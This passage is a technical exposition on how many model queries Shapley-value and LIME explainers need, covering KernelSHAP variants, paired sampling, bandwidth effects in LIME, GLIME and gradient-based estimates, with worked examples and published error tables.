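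The theorem does not state its constants, but they can be worked out from the proof. For 20 features and δ = 0.05, the d log(d/δ) term comes to about 10,000 queries. The other term depends on the residuals. For a Euclidean error of at most 0.1, it is about 45,000 queries if no residual exceeds 0.1. In the worst case for a value function between −1 and 1, it is 18 million, far more than the number of masks. The plain mask average needs 182,000 queries in both cases, so the regression guarantee is better when the model is nearly additive but useless when the residuals are close to the worst case.

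### A guarantee for KernelSHAP itself

Leverage SHAP changes the sampling probabilities, so its guarantee does not cover the version of KernelSHAP that people were already using. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that covers this version too, because it allows any sampling probabilities. They rescale the regression matrix to make its columns orthonormal, which turns the exact solution into a matrix product. An explainer can then solve the sampled regression, as KernelSHAP does, or estimate the product, as unbiased KernelSHAP does.

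Let p_S be the probability of drawing mask S in one draw, and let r_S be the residual of the Shapley fit on that mask. Define

G = d × Σ w(|S|) × r_S² / (C(d, |S|) × p_S)

where the sum runs over all masks except the empty and full ones. For a sampled regression, a number of queries on the order of

G/(δε²) + η log(d/δ)

keeps the Euclidean error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is again an absolute tolerance on the scores. The quantity η is the largest ratio of a mask's leverage score to its sampling probability, so it grows when a scheme neglects influential masks. For an estimator that averages, the η term disappears, but G then contains the outputs v(S) − v(none), less a chosen multiple of the mask size, in place of the residuals.

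Chen and colleagues compare choosing the mask size s by KernelSHAP's kernel weights, by the leverage scores, and by the geometric mean of the two. The geometric mean gives the probabilities that minimised the query bound for mask averages in the previous section.

| Sampling scheme | Probability of size s proportional to | Draws that keep 1 or 19 of 20 features | Order of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel weights | 1/(s(d − s)) | 30% | d log d |
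| Geometric mean | 1/√(s(d − s)) | 18% | d |
| Leverage scores | 1 | 11% | d |

If the mean squared residual is the same at every mask size, kernel weights and leverage scores give the same G, and the geometric mean gives a slightly smaller one. The differences are larger when the residuals are concentrated at certain sizes. Chen and colleagues show that the bound for kernel weights is at most a factor of log d worse than the one for leverage scores. The kernel-weight bound can be better by a factor of d/log d when the residuals are concentrated in very small and very large masks. They built an artificial model on which kernel weights and the geometric mean both clearly outperform leverage scores.

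On real data, leverage scores did slightly better than the geometric mean and clearly better than kernel weights. This may be because the residuals are largest for middle-sized masks, which is plausible since the fitted model matches v exactly on the empty and full masks. Chen and colleagues leave open whether kernel weights have an advantage for models used in practice, such as neural networks.

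A small δ requires more queries here than for mask averages, where Li and colleagues proved bounds that grow with log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ for all three schemes. Their vector inequality applies to averages of independent vectors, so it doesn't cover the solution of a sampled regression, which is not such an average.

A user can avoid most of these extra queries by repeating the estimation. Suppose each of several independent runs has an error of at most ε with probability 3/4. The probability that half or fewer of the runs are that accurate shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. If more than half are accurate, the user can then pick any run that is within 2ε of more than half of the runs. At least one of those runs is accurate, so the chosen run is within 3ε of the truth. The total number of queries then grows with log(1/δ), but the error tolerance is three times as wide.

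A user cannot work out from either theorem how many queries to make for a particular prediction, because G and γ both depend on the value of v at every mask. Computing them would take as many queries as computing the Shapley values exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Pairing each mask with its complement

The widely used SHAP library adds paired sampling to KernelSHAP. Whenever it queries a mask, it also queries the complement, which keeps exactly the features that the mask drops. Covert and Lee found that this improved accuracy considerably, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) later gave a full explanation.

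Every value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

- v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2
- v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2

Here Sᶜ is the complement of S. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. If feature i joins the set S in one order of entry, then in the reverse order it joins T, the set of all features outside S except i. T is the complement of S ∪ {i}, and T ∪ {i} is the complement of S. An even function has equal values on complements, so the contributions of i in the two orders cancel. Averaged over all orders, the even part therefore gives every feature a score of zero.

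Fumagalli and colleagues proved that paired masks split the regression into two problems, one for the odd part of v and one for the even part. The scores depend only on the odd problem, so even residuals no longer affect them. An interaction between two features leaves only even residuals. Paired KernelSHAP therefore recovers the exact Shapley values of any v without interactions among three or more features, as Mayer and Wüthrich had proved in 2025.

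The loan model is of this kind. Income alone gives 0.5, and savings and postcode together give 0.3, so the paired regression requires income's score minus the sum of the other two to equal 0.2. For savings, the corresponding difference is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. These two equations and the total of 0.7 give the exact Shapley values after six queries: 0.45 for income, 0.25 for savings and 0 for postcode. With 20 features and only pairwise interactions, 40 queries would be enough, out of more than a million masks.

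Musco and Witter's bound is also somewhat loose in this example. All of the loan model's residuals are even, so Leverage SHAP has no error once it has drawn two pairs. The bound still contains γ = 0.44, because γ includes the even residuals that pairing removes.

For mask averages, pairing is a mixed blessing. Li and colleagues derived the exact condition under which it lowers the mean squared error for a fixed number of queries. With the best sampling probabilities, the condition is

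d D* × E[v(S) v(Sᶜ)] + Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)² > 0

where D* is the constant from the previous section, E is the average over sampled masks, and φ̄ is the mean score. The condition always holds when v never changes sign, as with a probability. In the loan example, pairing reduces the error of the plain mask average from 1.43/m to 0.37/m.

But subtracting the constant 0.45 from v alone reduces the error to 0.21/m. Pairing after this subtraction raises the error back to 0.37/m, because any constant cancels in v(S) − v(Sᶜ) and pairing halves the number of independent draws. The condition fails for the centred function because masks with above-average outputs mostly have complements with below-average outputs. So an explainer that averages and already subtracts a good constant may do better without pairing.

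Pairing can in principle make regression estimates less accurate too. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that m queries give only m/2 rows for the odd problem, which increases the variance. In their experiments, however, paired sampling outperformed unpaired sampling on every data set. Musco and Witter found that pairing reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting of their sample-size experiment.

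### Fitting the interactions

With pairing, the remaining error comes from odd residuals, which arise from interactions among three or more features. Adding interaction terms to the regression can shrink them. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco did this in *PolySHAP* by replacing the linear function with a higher-degree polynomial. The best polynomial fit still has the same Shapley values as v, provided it uses the same weights and matches v on the empty and full masks. However, the regression needs at least as many suitable masks as terms, and the number of terms grows quickly. With 100 features, there are 161,700 possible three-way interactions.

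Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which keeps only terms that are odd and appear to matter. It uses functions that equal 1 or −1, depending on whether a mask keeps an even or odd number of features from a group. Such a function is odd exactly when the group has an odd number of features. OddSHAP first fits boosted decision trees to the queried masks and picks the odd-sized groups with the largest coefficients in the fitted trees. It then runs a paired regression on the single features and the chosen groups, with about ten queries for each term. With fewer than 10d queries, it skips the regression and returns the exact Shapley values of the fitted trees.

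Fumagalli and colleagues compared the methods on 30 predictions from each of eight models, using about 100 queries per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank. On a crime data set with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP. The improvement requires many queries, and the regression time grows with the cube of m unless the user caps the number of terms.

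Fitted trees can also serve as a correction, in a regression-adjusted approach that Witter and colleagues proposed in 2025 and Li and colleagues describe. The explainer fits a function h whose Shapley values are easy to compute, such as a set of decision trees. It calculates these values exactly, then adds a mask average of the differences v − h. The simplest h is a constant, which Adalina uses.

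Without the correction, the scores would converge to the Shapley values of h, and no number of queries would remove the gap. In Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison, the error on the crime data was 5.3 for the fitted trees alone and 0.56 with the correction. For DistilBERT, a language model, the correction reduced the error by a factor of about twelve.

### One error formula for most of these methods

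*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that the errors of regression-adjusted averages and KernelSHAP have the same form. For a wide class of estimators that draw masks independently, the error equals that of a mask average applied to v − h, plus a remainder that becomes negligible as m grows. The estimators differ only in their sampling probabilities and in h.

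For unbiased KernelSHAP, h is zero. For OFA, which keeps separate averages for each mask size, h comes from the group averages. For KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, h is the best linear fit to v, although neither method computes it from all the masks. For PolySHAP, h is the best polynomial fit. The regression methods are therefore regression-adjusted averages. For KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP without pairing, the leading term of the mean squared error is G/m, with the same G as in Chen and colleagues' theorem.

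In the loan example, this puts the estimators on one scale:

| Estimator | Mean squared Euclidean error |
|---|---|
| Mask average | 1.43/m |
| Mask average with pairing | 0.37/m |
| Mask average with the best constant subtracted | 0.21/m |
| Regression on independent masks | about 0.09/m for large m |
| Regression on paired masks | 0 after two different pairs |

The formula also suggests that the earlier query count was much higher than necessary. With 20 features and no residual above 0.1, G is at most 1.35 under leverage sampling. If the remainder is negligible, Chebyshev's inequality then gives about 2,700 queries for a Euclidean error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, compared with the 45,000 derived from Musco and Witter's proof.

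Liu and colleagues proved that, for a bounded v, the remainder is small enough to ignore after on the order of d log⁴ d queries for KernelSHAP and d log² d for Leverage SHAP. Their proof is for versions with a small penalty on large coefficients, and they don't specify the constants, so 2,700 is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

They also used the formula to design a new estimator, EASE, which chooses the sampling probabilities and h together. It uses some queries for a pilot sample, finds the probabilities that would minimize the leading error, and then draws fresh masks for the estimate. Ordinary regression picks h to fit v closely under fixed weights, which may not minimize the error in the scores. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, EASE had lower errors than existing estimators with the same number of queries.

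### Measured errors, and what tree models leave out

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight data sets with 4 to 101 features. For each data set, they trained an XGBoost model, which is a sum of many small decision trees. They computed the exact Shapley values with TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees, and ran each estimator 100 times. The table gives the mean of ‖φ̃ − φ‖²/‖φ‖² for four of the data sets, with ten queries per feature. Optimised KernelSHAP is the SHAP library's version, which uses pairing and avoids repeated masks.

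| Data set | Features | Queries | Plain KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 80 | 0.0300 | 0.00301 | 0.000249 |
| Adult | 12 | 120 | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.00416 |
| NHANES | 79 | 790 | 0.0542 | 0.00713 | 0.00505 |
| Communities | 101 | 1,010 | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Because these errors are squared, a value of 0.0139 on Communities corresponds to a typical Euclidean error of about 12% of the length of the score vector, against 15% for optimised KernelSHAP. On California, the figures are 1.6% and 5.5%. Most of the improvement on Communities comes from the steps that the SHAP library already had, which cut the squared error by a factor of five. Switching to leverage sampling cut it by a further factor of 1.7.

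The experiments do not test the theorem directly. The released program fixes the number of masks of each size in advance so that it makes exactly m queries, whereas the proof assumes independent draws. Musco and Witter believe that the guarantee still holds for this version but have not proved it. The experiments also use far fewer queries than the proof requires. For 101 features and δ = 0.05, the traced constants require about 60,000 queries for the d log(d/δ) term alone.

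A more serious limitation is the choice of models. Measuring the error requires exact Shapley values, which researchers usually get from tree models when there are many features. Chen and colleagues went up to 3,072 features with the CIFAR-10 image dataset, but they still explained tree models rather than the neural networks normally used for images.

Trees may be unusually easy to explain. Musco and Witter limited each tree to a depth of four, so any path through a tree tests at most four features. The model's value function therefore contains no interactions among five or more features, however many trees the model has. Pairing also removes the even part of this function. The experiments thus provide little evidence about models in which many features interact at once.

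Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison includes two neural networks, DistilBERT with 14 features and an image classifier with 16, for which they could evaluate every mask. One of the competing methods assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. Its error was one-fiftieth of Leverage SHAP's on a tree model for cancer data, but about twenty times as large as Leverage SHAP's on DistilBERT. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed with a separate estimate that such interactions are negligible in their tree models but substantial in the networks.

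OddSHAP's advantage was also smaller on the networks. Its error was lower than Leverage SHAP's by a factor of 1.7 on DistilBERT and 2.7 on the image classifier, compared with 4 to more than 600 on the tree models. OddSHAP uses boosted trees to choose its interactions, which may help it when the model is itself made of trees. The comparison can't be repeated on networks with hundreds of features, because nobody can compute the exact scores it requires.

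## How many samples does LIME need, and what does it converge to?

LIME also fits a linear model to masked copies of the input, but no set of axioms determines its weights. They depend on a bandwidth ν that the user can change. Each bandwidth gives a different target, so LIME's convergence rate is defined only once ν is fixed.

### What the bandwidth does

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui write the weight of a copy that keeps k of its d patches as

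π = exp( −(1 − √(k/d))² / (2ν²) )

The expression 1 − √(k/d) is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and the full mask. It is 0 for the original image and 1 for an image with every patch replaced. LIME then chooses an intercept β₀ and scores β₁, …, β_d that minimise

Σ π × [ output − β₀ − (sum of βᵢ over the patches kept) ]² + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

where the first sum runs over the m copies. The defaults for images are m = 1,000, ν = 0.25 and λ = 1. At these settings the penalty shrinks the scores by less than 1%, so the theory can reasonably set λ to zero.

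LIME's default weights are only weakly local. A copy with half its patches replaced still gets a weight of 0.50. Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 patches in a typical photograph. With that many patches, weighting raises the average share of patches kept from 50% to only 51%.

LIME's scores have simple limits when the bandwidth ν is very large or very small. As ν grows, all weights approach 1, and Garreau and Mardaoui show that a patch's score becomes twice the difference between the mean output over copies that keep it and the mean over all copies. This equals the mean over copies that keep the patch minus the mean over copies that drop it, which is the Banzhaf value. As ν shrinks towards zero, only the original and the copies with a single patch replaced still influence the fit. A linear model with an intercept can match those d + 1 outputs exactly, so each patch's score becomes v(all)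 minus the value without that patch.

The same weights applied to the loan model from the first section give these targets:

| Bandwidth | Income | Savings | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Default, 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.86 |
| Very large | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.70 |

The applicant who was thinking of spending the savings needed the 0.4 in the first row, and computing that whole row takes only d + 1 queries.

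### A proof that asks for 10^46 queries

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gave the first theoretical analysis of LIME, for tabular data and linear models. Later papers adapted its proof to text and images.

Without the penalty, the regression has the solution β̂ = Σ̂⁻¹Γ̂. The matrix Σ̂ records how often pairs of patches appear together in the weighted sample, and the vector Γ̂ records the weighted average output over copies that keep each patch. Both are averages over independent copies, with limits Σ and Γ, so LIME's target is β = Σ⁻¹Γ. For a matrix, ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The proof has four steps:

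1. A matrix version of Hoeffding's inequality shows that Σ̂ is close to Σ. The probability that ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ reaches t is at most 4d exp(−mt²/(32d²)).
2. A direct calculation bounds the inverse of the limit: ‖Σ⁻¹‖ ≤ 8d e^(1/ν²).
3. An inequality like the one in step 1 shows that Γ̂ is close to Γ.
4. Once Σ̂ is close enough to Σ, the error in the scores is at most 2‖Σ⁻¹‖ ‖Γ̂ − Γ‖ + 2‖Σ⁻¹‖² ‖Γ‖ ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖.

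The second term in step 4 determines the number of queries. To keep it below ε/2, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ must be at most ε/(4‖Σ⁻¹‖²‖Γ‖). The count from step 1 grows with the inverse square of that tolerance, so it contains the fourth power of ‖Σ⁻¹‖. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, ‖Γ‖ is at most about √d, and the result is

m ≥ 2²¹ d⁷ e^(4/ν²) ln(8d/δ) / ε²

With 20 patches, a Euclidean error of at most 0.1, a failure probability of 5% and the default bandwidth, the bound is about 10^46 queries, although there are only about a million possible masks. With 60 patches, it is about 3 × 10^49 queries, compared with about 10^18 masks. The bound is worse for text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) proved a bound of order d⁹e^(10/ν²)/ε², in which the exponential factor alone is about 10^69 at the default bandwidth. By default, LIME makes 5,000 queries per text.

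Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their error bound is loose when d is large or ν is small. Most of the excess comes from step 2, which treats every weight as if it were the smallest possible one, e^(−1/(2ν²)). This is the weight of a copy with every patch replaced. At the default bandwidth it is about 0.0003, while the average weight is about 0.5. For 20 patches, the bound on ‖Σ⁻¹‖ is 1.4 billion, while the true value is about 63.

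Even with the true value, the proof still requires about 5 × 10^16 queries. One reason is that step 4 adds up the errors in Σ̂ and Γ̂, although they largely cancel in a regression. As with KernelSHAP, they would cancel completely if the patches did not interact.

Garreau and Mardaoui see little hope of a much better rate from this technique, because ‖Σ⁻¹‖ really does grow in proportion to d. But their own formula for Σ opens another route. The matrix depends only on d and ν, so the explainer can compute it exactly and estimate only Γ, as unbiased KernelSHAP does with its matrix. The scores are then a plain average of independent vectors, and the vector inequality that Li and colleagues used for Shapley values applies. For 20 patches at the default bandwidth, the average squared length of those vectors is at most about 89, which gives

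4 × 89 / 0.01 × ln 40 ≈ 130,000 queries

This is somewhat fewer than the 182,000 needed for a Shapley mask average under the same requirements. The guarantee covers a variant of LIME, since LIME itself uses the sampled matrix, but both have the same target.

For LIME's own regression, the usual large-sample formula gives an estimate of the error but not a guarantee. If the model's outputs jump at random between −1 and 1 from mask to mask, the mean squared Euclidean error after m queries is about 90/m. A typical error of 0.1 then takes about 9,000 queries, and the default of 1,000 gives a typical error of 0.3. Real models usually need fewer queries for the same accuracy. So at its default settings for images, LIME converges about as fast as the Shapley estimators, and the huge number of samples in the guarantee comes from the proof.

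In other settings the exponential is partly real. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed a version for tabular data that draws altered copies from a normal distribution and gives each a weight that falls with its squared distance from the input, summed over all features. A typical copy lies further away when there are more features. If ν equals the standard deviation of the data, the average weight at least halves with every two extra features, and a few nearby copies then dominate the regression. With 50 features, 10,000 copies carry about as much information as eight equally weighted ones, even for an input at the centre of the data.

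### What LIME finds in simple models

Because the papers give formulas for the target, one can check it on models whose workings are known.

Garreau and Mardaoui began with a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one patch and replacing that patch hides it, the patch scores 1 and the rest score 0. If the shape spans p such patches, each scores about 1/2^(p−1) at a large bandwidth. LIME with 1,000 copies of a handwritten digit closely matched these predictions in five runs. The scores identify the right patches, but their sizes don't show how much of the shape each patch contains. For example, a shape that spills over by one pixel into a second patch gives both patches a score of about one half.

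For a linear model, a patch's score is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. The bandwidth does not affect this score, because a linear surrogate fits a linear model equally well at every scale. The explanation LIME converges to is also additive in the model, so for a random forest it is the average of the explanations for the individual trees.

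Tabular data are less straightforward because LIME discretises them. By default it cuts each feature's range at the quartiles of the training data, and the regression uses only whether a copy's value lies in the same quarter as the original. For a linear model, a feature's score is its slope times the difference between the feature's weighted average over copies inside the quarter and its weighted average over copies outside it. This difference depends on where the original value lies within its quarter.

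Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that the model ignores. At ν = 1, the eight irrelevant features correctly scored zero, apart from sampling noise. But x₁ scored 11.4 and x₂ scored −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both. At ν = 0.53, x₂ scored zero.

A feature's score can vanish like this at one particular bandwidth. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, so its third quarter runs from 0 to 0.67, and the input has the value 0.43. The weights pull the sample towards the input, and with ν = 0.53 the weighted copies centre on 0.43/(1 + 0.53²) = 0.34, the middle of the quarter. The weighted averages inside and outside the quarter are then equal, so the score is zero however large the slope. A user who saw this would conclude that the model ignores the feature, and more queries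 would only bring the estimate closer to zero.

This analysis measures distance between the inputs themselves, whereas LIME's default for tabular data compares the lists of ones and zeros. Mardaoui and Garreau report that a later analysis, much closer to the default implementation, also found cancelled features.

In text, changing the bandwidth can even reverse the sign of a score. LIME makes altered copies of a text by deleting words. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" in one document against the bandwidth. The score was negative near ν = 0.1 and positive above 0.2, including at the default of 0.25. They proved that the scores settle around a single vector for each fixed bandwidth, so both signs are converged results. With a small bandwidth, the score measures the effect of deleting "came" from a nearly complete text, while with a larger one it averages over texts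 that have also lost many other words. The word can plausibly lower the output in the first case and raise it in the second.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth ν, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Users can choose better if they have a specific question. For example, measuring the effect of deleting one word requires a very small bandwidth, or simply one extra query per word.

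### When small weights make LIME unstable

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that LIME's explanations of photographs changed a lot from run to run, and traced the problem to tiny weights. They measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, the number of patches two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one list. At a bandwidth of 0.25, LIME's lists of the top 20 patches had an average index of about 0.4 even after more than 2,000 queries, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 patches.

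Although 0.25 is also the default bandwidth, Tan and colleagues measured distance differently. They set LIME to use Euclidean distance, citing a recommendation for images, where Garreau and Mardaoui describe cosine distance as the default. A copy with r patches replaced then gets the weight

π = exp(−r/ν²)

With Euclidean distance and ν = 0.25, each replaced patch multiplies a copy's weight by e^(−16), or about one ten-millionth. If the image has 20 patches, a typical copy has ten replaced and a weight of about 10^(−70). With cosine distance, the same copy has a weight of 0.50. Euclidean distance would need a bandwidth of about 3.8 to give it that weight.

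With such weights, only copies with at most one patch replaced matter. If a fair coin flip decides whether to replace each of 20 patches, about 2 in 100,000 copies meet that condition, so a run of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. The penalty, which is harmless under cosine distance, then far outweighs the data and pushes all scores towards zero. The small scores that remain depend mostly on whichever copies happened to keep the most patches, and those copies change with the random seed.

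Tan and colleagues proved that LIME's error is small after a number of queries on the order of

d⁵ 2^(4d) e^(4/ν²) ln(d/δ) / ε²

The main text of their paper states a weaker version with d⁹2^(8d)e^(8/ν²), but the appendix proves this one. The proof has the same four steps as before. The factor 2^(4d) again comes from the fourth power of ‖Σ⁻¹‖, which the proof bounds by a multiple of 2^d e^(1/ν²). At a small bandwidth, ‖Σ⁻¹‖ is about that large, because almost all the weight belongs to masks that coin flips rarely produce. At a large bandwidth, the weights are nearly equal, so ‖Σ⁻¹‖ is far smaller than the bound and the factor is an artefact of the proof.

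GLIME-Binomial draws higher-weight masks more often instead of weighting them more heavily in the fit. The weight exp(−r/ν²) is a product with one factor for each replaced patch, so sampling in proportion to it is easy. The explainer keeps each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/ν²)) and gives all copies equal weight. The method has the same target as LIME once the penalty is rescaled. Its query bound is of order d⁵e^(4/ν²) ln(d/δ)/ε², without LIME's factor of 2^(4d), which is about 10^24 for 20 patches.

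Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial gives stable explanations after 200 to 400 queries at ν = 0.25. The table shows the average Jaccard index of its top 20 patches over ten random seeds, and the probability, calculated from the formula, that a given patch is missing from a given copy.

| Bandwidth (Euclidean) | Chance that a copy replaces a given patch | Index at 128 queries | Index at 1,024 queries |
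|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The first row deserves little trust, even though it looks like the best result. For an image with 60 patches, all 1,024 copies drawn by this formula would be identical to the original in more than 99% of runs. If the software divides the exponent by two, as the formula from Garreau and Mardaoui does, the chance of replacing a patch rises to 1 in 3,000, but about 70% of the patches would still remain unchanged in every copy. The regression can't separate the effects of those patches. Runs can agree almost perfectly without measuring what the patches do, because they query nearly the same image over and over.

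This also explains why the bound for GLIME-Binomial keeps the factor e^(4/ν²). At ν = 0.25, a given patch drops out only about once in nine million copies. At that bandwidth, however, the target is practically the effect of replacing each patch alone, which can be computed from d + 1 chosen queries without sampling.

The last row is the closest to LIME's cosine default, since its copies keep each patch with a probability near one half. Two runs with 1,024 queries then share about 16 of their top 20 patches, and the remaining disagreement is sampling error. Tan and colleagues found that removing the weights or the penalty from LIME made little difference to its stability in that range.

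### From masks to gradients

Masking replaces a whole feature, even when the user cares about small changes. Tan and colleagues found that the average distance between a photograph and LIME's masked copies of it is about 0.7 times the photograph's length as a vector of pixels. For continuous features, an explainer can instead add a little random noise to the input and estimate the model's slope near that input.

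Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) compared two attribution methods, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input, so it needs access to the gradient. C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous data, needs only to query the model. It samples points from a normal distribution centred on the input, with standard deviation σ in every feature, and fits an ordinary linear regression with no bins, weights or penalty.

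C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same scores when the noise is normally distributed. As the number of copies grows, C-LIME's score for feature i approaches the covariance between the output and feature i, divided by σ², while SmoothGrad's score approaches the average partial derivative with respect to feature i. These limits are equal by Stein's lemma, which follows from integration by parts because the derivative of the normal density at a point is the density times −(signed distance from the centre)/σ².

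They differ in how many copies they need. For SmoothGrad, Agarwal and colleagues proved that a number on the order of

(G/ε)² ln(d/δ)

keeps the Euclidean error below ε, where G bounds the length of the gradient. The dimension enters only through a logarithm because each gradient supplies all d slopes at once. For C-LIME, the bound has an extra factor of d. With outputs between −1 and 1 it is of order

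d ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

When σ is small and the second term in the minimum is the smallest, halving σ multiplies this count by 64. But in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, C-LIME and SmoothGrad both converged faster at smaller σ. Both needed far fewer copies than the theory predicts, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than C-LIME.

The residuals of the regression explain the difference. In large samples, the mean squared error of the C-LIME scores is about dτ²/(mσ²), where τ² is the mean squared residual. If the model is smooth, a linear fit improves as the neighbourhood shrinks. The residuals fall in proportion to σ², so τ² falls as σ⁴ and the mean squared error falls as σ². If the output jumps right at the input, the residuals stay the same size and the mean squared error grows as 1/σ². The theorem has to cover both cases. Its dependence on ‖x‖, the distance of the input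 from the origin, is an artefact of the proof, since moving the origin does not change the slopes of a regression with an intercept.

A small σ weakens the guarantee that similar inputs get similar explanations. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the target changes by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between two inputs, so halving σ doubles the difference this bound allows.

LIME's scores for image patches are related to gradients too. Garreau and Mardaoui compared them with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the image and multiplies it by the difference between the image and the baseline. For a one-layer network on small images, the top five patches from the two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.99. For InceptionV3, a large image classifier, it was 0.35, well above the 0.05 expected from chance but far from full agreement. The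 relation does not hold for decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Estimating a gradient from queries alone

The simplest black-box estimate of a gradient changes one feature at a time by a small amount μ and divides each change in the output by μ. This takes d + 1 queries. A common alternative uses random directions. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, use it to search for small changes to an input, such as a loan application, that would change a classifier's decision. Their method draws q random directions u₁, …, u_q of length 1 and computes

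ĝ = (d/q) Σ [ f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x) ] / μ × uⱼ

The printed formula divides by μ a second time, apparently by mistake. A random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length, and the factor d corrects for this.

If the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, Dhurandhar and colleagues bound the mean squared error by a constant times

(1 + d/q) ‖∇f‖² + μ²L²d²

The first term comes from the random directions and the second from the curvature of the model. As stated, the bound cannot be used to show that the estimate converges, because the first term never falls below ‖∇f‖² however large q is. For a linear model, the exact mean squared error is (d − 1)/q × ‖∇f‖², which goes to zero as q grows. With 20 features, reducing the typical error to 10% of the gradient's length takes 1,900 directions.

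Changing one feature at a time would give the exact gradient of that linear model after 21 queries. C-LIME would too, because regression corrects for the overlap between random directions, which a plain average leaves in as noise. Regression had the same advantage over mask averages in the previous section. Random directions are mainly useful when d + 1 queries are too many, for instance in an optimiser that takes many steps and can tolerate a rough gradient at each one.

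A smaller μ reduces the second term. For a smooth model, each finite-difference slope is off by at most Lμ/2, and the estimator multiplies that error by d. But a very small μ amplifies rounding in the model's outputs. If a service reports probabilities to three decimal places, rounding can change the difference between two outputs by up to 0.001, which becomes an error of up to 1 in the estimated slope when μ = 0.001. For decision trees, the estimate is usually exactly zero when μ is small, since the output only changes when a feature crosses a threshold. A larger μ reaches those thresholds, but it also changes the target from the gradient at the input to an average over a neighbourhood of radius μ, much as the bandwidth changes the target in LIME.

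## Can an explanation of many features be had from few queries?

For a model without interactions, d + 1 queries are enough to find every score exactly, one with the empty mask and one with each feature alone. Fewer are not enough in general, because an additive model has d + 1 unknowns (the baseline output and the d scores). With d queries there are only d equations, so another additive model with different scores fits the same outputs. The masks also have to be well chosen. If every mask keeps or drops income and savings together, only the sum of their scores can be found.

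Making 21 queries to explain a decision on a loan file with 20 entries takes almost no compute, but making 6,001 queries to a language model reading a 6,000-word contract takes a lot. Whether fewer queries are enough depends on what the explainer may assume about the model.

### What interactions cost

Interactions add a part of v that no sum of scores can fit, and this part acts like noise in the regression. Chen and Price (2017), in *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification*, studied least squares when the rows are known but the outputs must be queried, as they must be for an explainer. They proved that on the order of d/ε outputs are enough to bring the fit within a relative tolerance ε of the best one, and that no method can improve on this order in the worst case.

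Their lower bound uses an additive signal with independent normal noise of variance σ². With d unknowns and m outputs, the fit's mean squared error is at best about dσ²/m, so getting it below εσ² takes d/ε outputs. A deterministic model has no noise, but if an explainer never repeats a mask, a value function with an independent random residual at every mask gives it the same kind of outputs as a noisy signal.

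Leverage-score sampling needs an extra d log d queries because it draws masks independently. Similarly, someone collecting a set of 20 equally likely coupons by drawing one at a time needs 72 draws on average, because later draws mostly repeat earlier ones. Chen and Price avoid this by letting each draw depend on the previous ones. Musco and Witter note that it is unclear how to do this efficiently for a matrix with 2^d rows.

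The constant can also be calculated for masks if v is additive apart from an independent normal residual with standard deviation τ at each mask. A query gives the most information about the differences between scores when its mask keeps half the features. Even if every query were that informative, no method could guarantee a mean squared Euclidean error in the additive scores below 4(d − 1)²τ²/(dm), which is 72τ²/m for 20 features. The leading error of unpaired regression with leverage sampling is 135τ²/m. A better choice of masks could therefore save less than half the queries for value functions like this one, and larger savings would require some structure in v.

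### A model that responds to a single mask

Computing an exact explanation without assumptions requires querying every mask, because the explainer cannot detect a change in a value it never queried. *Local Shapley* (2026), a paper on pricing training data, makes this argument even for algorithms that choose each query based on earlier answers.

Musco and Witter use an extreme case to show why the choice of error measure matters. Take 20 features and let v be 1 for one particular mask that keeps ten of them, and 0 for the other 1,048,575. For each of the ten features, only one marginal contribution differs from zero. Its weight in the Shapley formula is 9! × 10!/20!, so the score is

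1/(20 × 92,378) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁷

The other ten features have the same score with a minus sign, because adding any of them to the responsive mask turns the output back to 0.

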